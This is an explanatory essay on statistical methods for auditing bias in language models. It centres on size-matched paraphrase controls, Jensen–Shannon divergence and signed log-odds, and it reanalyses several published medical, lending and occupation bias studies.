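Yang and colleagues gave a small language model 919 medical exam questions, leaving out any in which the patient's gender was relevant to the diagnosis. When they reworded one sentence of each question and left the gender alone, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. When they swapped the patient's gender, it changed 14.9%, a difference of about seven questions. Without the paraphrase control, the 14.9% would look like evidence of gender bias.

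A larger model changed fewer answers, 7.4% after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording, a statistically significant difference of 13 questions. The two models' results are compatible, because the p-values imply a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points for the small model and 1.5 for the large one. Gender could therefore account for an extra one or two points in both. But a tester who looked only at the gender swaps would have greatly overestimated the effect of gender.

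A gender swap changes both the gender and the wording of a text (a compound treatment, in causal inference), so a model that is brittle to rewording can look biased. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports a related effect in models that judge whether a text is biased. With typos and informal spelling added, these models wrongly found bias in neutral texts more often than they missed real bias.

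### A paraphrase of the same size

The remedy is to compare each targeted edit with a harmless one. Yang and colleagues measure the share of tokens (the pieces in which the model reads text) that the targeted edit changes, then have GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original text, changing the same share. GPT-5.2 gets up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of that share. If none succeeds, they normally keep the paraphrase that comes closest without exceeding it.

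One of their texts is a 58-token message from a 28-year-old woman whose arms hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token, and so does the matching paraphrase, which turns a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache".

The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit being tested, because larger rewordings change more answers. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether patients could look after themselves at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%. A paraphrase that is too large would therefore make a one-word gender swap look harmless, and one that is too small would make a rewritten paragraph look harmful.

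As a simpler control, they also began the text with an irrelevant sentence, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment".

### Measuring how far an answer moves

To register changes that a flip rate misses, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.85, Yang and colleagues compare the probabilities directly with Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). If $P$ and $Q$ are the model's probabilities for the possible answers before and after the edit, and $M$ is the average of the two, then

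$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

where $k$ runs over the answers. JSD is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

JSD doesn't show the direction of the change. For that, Yang and colleagues use the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of one of two answers. They fit the regression

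$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change in log-odds for text $i$, $d_i$ is +1 if the edit made the person female and −1 if it made the person male, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining variation. The coefficient $\beta$ is the average shift towards or away from the answer when the edit makes the person female.

The measures can disagree completely:

| Probability of "yes" | Does the label flip? | JSD | Change in log-odds |
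|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.85 | No | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| 0.51 to 0.49 | Yes | 0.0003 | −0.08 |

The change that flips the label has a Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) about 70 times smaller than the change that doesn't. In simulations with effects of known size, JSD reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate nearly always missed.

Yang and colleagues apply the control with JSD by subtracting, for each text, the divergence caused by the paraphrase from the divergence caused by the targeted edit. They then test whether the average difference is above zero.

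### Medical advice

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, tested whether models and people change their medical advice when only the style of a text or the patient's gender changes. They swapped or removed the gender in patients' messages and summaries, or added hedges ("maybe", "sort of") or colourful language ("wow", "really"). Four models and 36 medical students then answered yes or no to three questions: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed resources such as a lab test. Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that gender and style affected the models more than the students.

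Yang and colleagues repeated the model half of this experiment on 100 texts with two Llama 3.1 models, adding paraphrases as a control. They ran 120 tests, covering four kinds of edit, three questions, two models and five measures. After correction for the number of tests, only 5 showed a larger effect than paraphrasing, all for colourful language on the smaller model. Colourful language flipped that model's answers about managing at home more often than paraphrasing did, by 17 percentage points. None of the gender edits had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing, or even than the irrelevant sentence.

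This is good evidence against a large effect specific to gender in these two models. It doesn't refute the comparison with people, because no students read the paraphrases. The models might be more sensitive than students to wording in general.

The original comparison has another weakness, however. It relied on mutual information, which measures how much the answer to the original text reveals about the answer to the edited one. A high value suggests stable decisions, but mutual information is necessarily low when nearly all the answers are the same. In the repeat experiment, the smaller Llama model recommended resources for 99 of the 100 original texts. Even if it had never changed an answer, its mutual information would have been only

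$$-0.99\ln 0.99 - 0.01\ln 0.01 \approx 0.056$$

People who split evenly between yes and no would get the same value if they repeated their earlier answers only two thirds of the time. The models in the original study also gave nearly uniform answers to two of the three questions, so the measure may account for some of their apparent instability.

### Visas, loans and other decisions

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) wrote 70 scenarios, known as DiscrimEval, in which a model decides whether to approve, for example, a visa or a loan. They varied the applicant's stated age, race and gender. Claude 2.0 treated women, non-binary people and people of other races more favourably than a white 60-year-old man, and older people less favourably.

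Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the two Llama models. In the larger one, describing the applicant as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to raise a 50% chance to 73%. But none of the 14 comparisons with the white 60-year-old man, in either model, showed a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase of the same size.

This null result is weaker than it sounds, because all five measures in the test ignore which answer an edit favours. Suppose describing applicants as Black raises the log-odds by 1 in every scenario, while paraphrasing raises them by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the other half. If all the scenarios start from an even chance, the two edits have the same average JSD, even though only the first helps applicants on average. The discrimination score Tamkin and colleagues used is a signed average, so it would detect this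 difference.

Yang and colleagues explain that their regression doesn't fit DiscrimEval as well, because each comparison uses the same reference person instead of swapping in both directions. They could still have compared the average signed shift after naming a race with the average signed shift after paraphrasing. Without that comparison, the result shows only that naming a race moved the answers no further than paraphrasing did.

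Tamkin and colleagues had also checked the effect of wording by rewriting the scenarios in six other styles, including a bulleted list, an emotional plea and a sloppy version with typos. The size of the effects varied, but their direction stayed largely the same. This is evidence of a consistent preference in Claude 2.0, which Yang and colleagues didn't retest.

### Professors and nurses

Using the signed measure, Yang and colleagues found a clear gender effect in 4,472 real biographies of professors and nurses from the Bias in Bios collection. They asked two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which of the two professions each person had. Changing the person's gender to female in the text lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.52 in the smaller model and 0.49 in the larger one.

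The shift was far too consistent to be chance, but it rarely changed the predicted profession. Gender swaps flipped labels only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. The log-odds were usually far from zero (their standard deviation was about 15 to 20), so a shift of half a unit was seldom enough to change the label. It would matter more for a borderline biography, where the same shift would lower an even chance of "professor" to 38%. The harm from this association therefore depends on how often a real system classifies borderline biographies.

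### Could the control hide a real bias?

A control that is too strict would make every model look fair. To check that theirs was not, Yang and colleagues swapped the patients' gender again but asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one, while paraphrasing changed almost no answers. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making each patient one year older. In the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no effect beyond paraphrasing. The fifth was barely significant (p = 0.046), an unsurprising result among five tests.

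The positive control shows that the method can detect an enormous effect, but it is little evidence that the method can detect one the size of the effect in Bias in Bios. Judging by the published p-values, the JSD result there would be roughly one standard error with 100 texts, while a MedPerturb result needed about 2.6 standard errors to be significant after correction. The MedPerturb reanalysis would therefore usually have missed a gender effect of that size, although the comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their medical samples are small and that their null results don't prove there is no effect.

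Vohra and Ravikiran used a more demanding positive control in their study of job, loan and emergency cases. They planted artificial disparities of known size in the emergency rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 places at 0.48 and one of 0.10 at 0.08, but the second estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

They also used equivalence tests, in which researchers choose a difference that would matter and check whether the data rule it out. For hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as 0.067 places for Black applicants, which was the largest penalty an earlier study of charitable aid had found for any group. They couldn't rule out a penalty of that size for loans or emergency care. Reporting a null result with such a limit is much more useful than reporting only that nothing was significant.

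#### Harmless rewordings that aren't

Paraphrases can also change the meaning. Yang and colleagues present the message about arm pain as a successful match, but a "fairly intense" ache arguably sounds worse than a "somewhat intense" one. If a model rates it as more serious, the paraphrase has changed more than the wording, and the effect of the gender swap is being compared with one that is too large. Such errors make the control conservative, so its positive results are more convincing and its null results less so.

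Large edits are also difficult to match in size. For the gender edits, 98% of the paraphrases came within the tolerance. Among texts where the targeted edit changed over 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases came within it, and the rest all changed too little. This mismatch may have slightly exaggerated the effect of colourful language, the only kind of edit that passed the test.

#### Harm without bias

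For the person affected, the cause of a changed answer may not matter. If a model tells a woman to stay at home and would have sent a man with the same symptoms to a clinic, she is worse off even if a different adjective would have had the same effect. The paraphrase result is arguably the more alarming one, since it means that about one medical answer in seven depended on wording of no importance. (Newer models also change some answers after small edits, as *Brittlebench* found.)

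The cause matters more to the developer who has to fix the problem, because taking the majority answer across several wordings of the question should reduce brittleness but would leave a consistent bias in place.

### Other controls

Neither Gourabathina and colleagues nor Tamkin and colleagues appear to have published a reply. Several other studies from 2026 use different controls for the same problem.

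The simplest control is to run the unchanged prompt again, as Nghiem and colleagues did with their résumé summaries. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, had a model make decisions about 16 invented patients ten times each. Two runs with the same text disagreed 8.7% of the time on average. The rate was lowest, at 2.2%, for sending a patient to intensive care and highest, at 17.9%, for caution about controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria.

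They also show why a flip rate no higher than this background rate isn't evidence of fairness. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the probabilities of a decision for two descriptions of a patient. The expected flip rate between them is

$$p_0(1-p_1) + p_1(1-p_0) = \frac{f_0 + f_1}{2} + (p_1 - p_0)^2$$

where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the rates at which two runs with the same description disagree. The effect of the description enters only as a square. Suppose a model recommends a painkiller to 50% of men and 60% of women with the same symptoms, deciding at random each time. Two runs for the same man disagree 50% of the time, and so do a run for a man and a run for a woman. The flip rate shows nothing, although women get the drug more often by 10 percentage points. The same arithmetic applies if the comparison is with a paraphrase that has no effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether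 the flips go mostly in one direction.

Rerunning the prompt measures randomness in the output but not sensitivity to wording. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models about 200 stereotypes and found that answers differed in 6.3% of cases across three identical requests and in 10.5% across three equivalent wordings. Yang and colleagues found a larger gap on MedPerturb. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 changed the answers more than rerunning the prompt did, but 12 of those 14 did not change them significantly more than paraphrasing did. Part of this gap may arise because the comparison with paraphrases used a different, stricter test.

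Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, combined a rerun check with equivalence tests. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on descriptions of patients in pain. They compared each patient with a White man who had the same case, using the same random seed (the number that sets a model's random choices). None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction, and the data ruled out any difference of a full point on the 10-point pain scale. The results for opioid decisions were much less certain, because a smaller study of four models couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Young and Matthews say these results don't prove that there are no differences in opioid decisions.

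Inserting a placebo word is a control closer to the paraphrase. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted "White", "Black" or the placebo "standing" in the same position. Averaged over five models, "Black" raised the score on a selection task by 0.102 and "White" raised it by 0.025, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008. Insertion alone doesn't explain the effect of "Black" here, so not every demographic effect disappears under a control. One placebo word is a weak basis for comparison, though, and several would show how much the score varies among harmless insertions.

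### Translation and the earlier name swaps

Yang and colleagues came closest to the earlier name-swap studies when they repeated Q-Pain, a test that Logé and colleagues published in 2021. Its 50 cases describe patients in pain, with slots for a name, race and gender. The original study found that the 2019 model GPT-2 treated some groups worse, particularly Asian men. The repeat found significant differences in 5 of 28 comparisons between groups. But 18 of the 28 matching paraphrases also significantly changed the probability of refusing treatment, including the paraphrases matched to 4 of the 5 significant group differences. This makes race a doubtful explanation for GPT-2's behaviour, though a significant paraphrase effect doesn't prove that wording caused the group difference.

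No one appears to have applied the paraphrase control to the sentiment and toxicity classifiers in the older studies. It would be easy to do, since these classifiers give each text a score and need no sampling. Prabhakaran and colleagues replaced a pronoun in each comment with famous names, and a tester could score an equal number of paraphrases of the same comment. The range of scores across 20 names could then be compared fairly with the range across 20 paraphrases. ScoreSens, their signed average for each name, would be compared with the average signed shift after paraphrasing.

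For comparisons between groups, a swap within one group, such as Keisha for Aaliyah in *EQUITRIAGE*, would be a better control than a paraphrase because it also replaces one name with another.

Apparently no published study of translation has used the paraphrase control either. Studies of brittleness need it less, because they are looking for effects of harmless rewording. It would be useful for claims of bias, such as the finding that "pretty" makes a system more likely to translate a baker as a woman, although Troles and Schmid's unrelated adjectives already served a similar purpose in that study. Researchers with access to the model could compare the probabilities of the masculine and feminine articles, a choice between two answers much like yes or no.

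Whole translations are harder to compare. They have no short list of possible answers, so Yang and colleagues' version of JSD doesn't work, and *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey of such methods, notes how difficult it is to judge whether two generated texts are equivalent. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, offer a partial solution for language models:

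1. Generate several outputs for the original text and several for the edited one.
2. Measure the similarity in meaning between pairs of outputs, using sentence embeddings.
3. Compare the similarities among the original's outputs with those between the two sets.
4. Shuffle the outputs between the sets many times to see how large a difference chance would produce.

A tester could run the test once with a gender swap and once with a paraphrase that changes the source by the same amount, then compare how much the output changes in each case. People would still have to check some of the results, because a correct translation may also change when the wording or gender in the source changes.

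Many dedicated translation systems give the same output every time, so paraphrases are a more useful control than reruns. Developers could also use paraphrases to set thresholds in existing tools instead of guessing them. The tool in *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (2020), for example, reports a possible error when two translations of the same phrase differ by more than a threshold that the developer chooses. That threshold could instead be set, for instance, at a level that only 5% of the differences caused by harmless paraphrases exceed.
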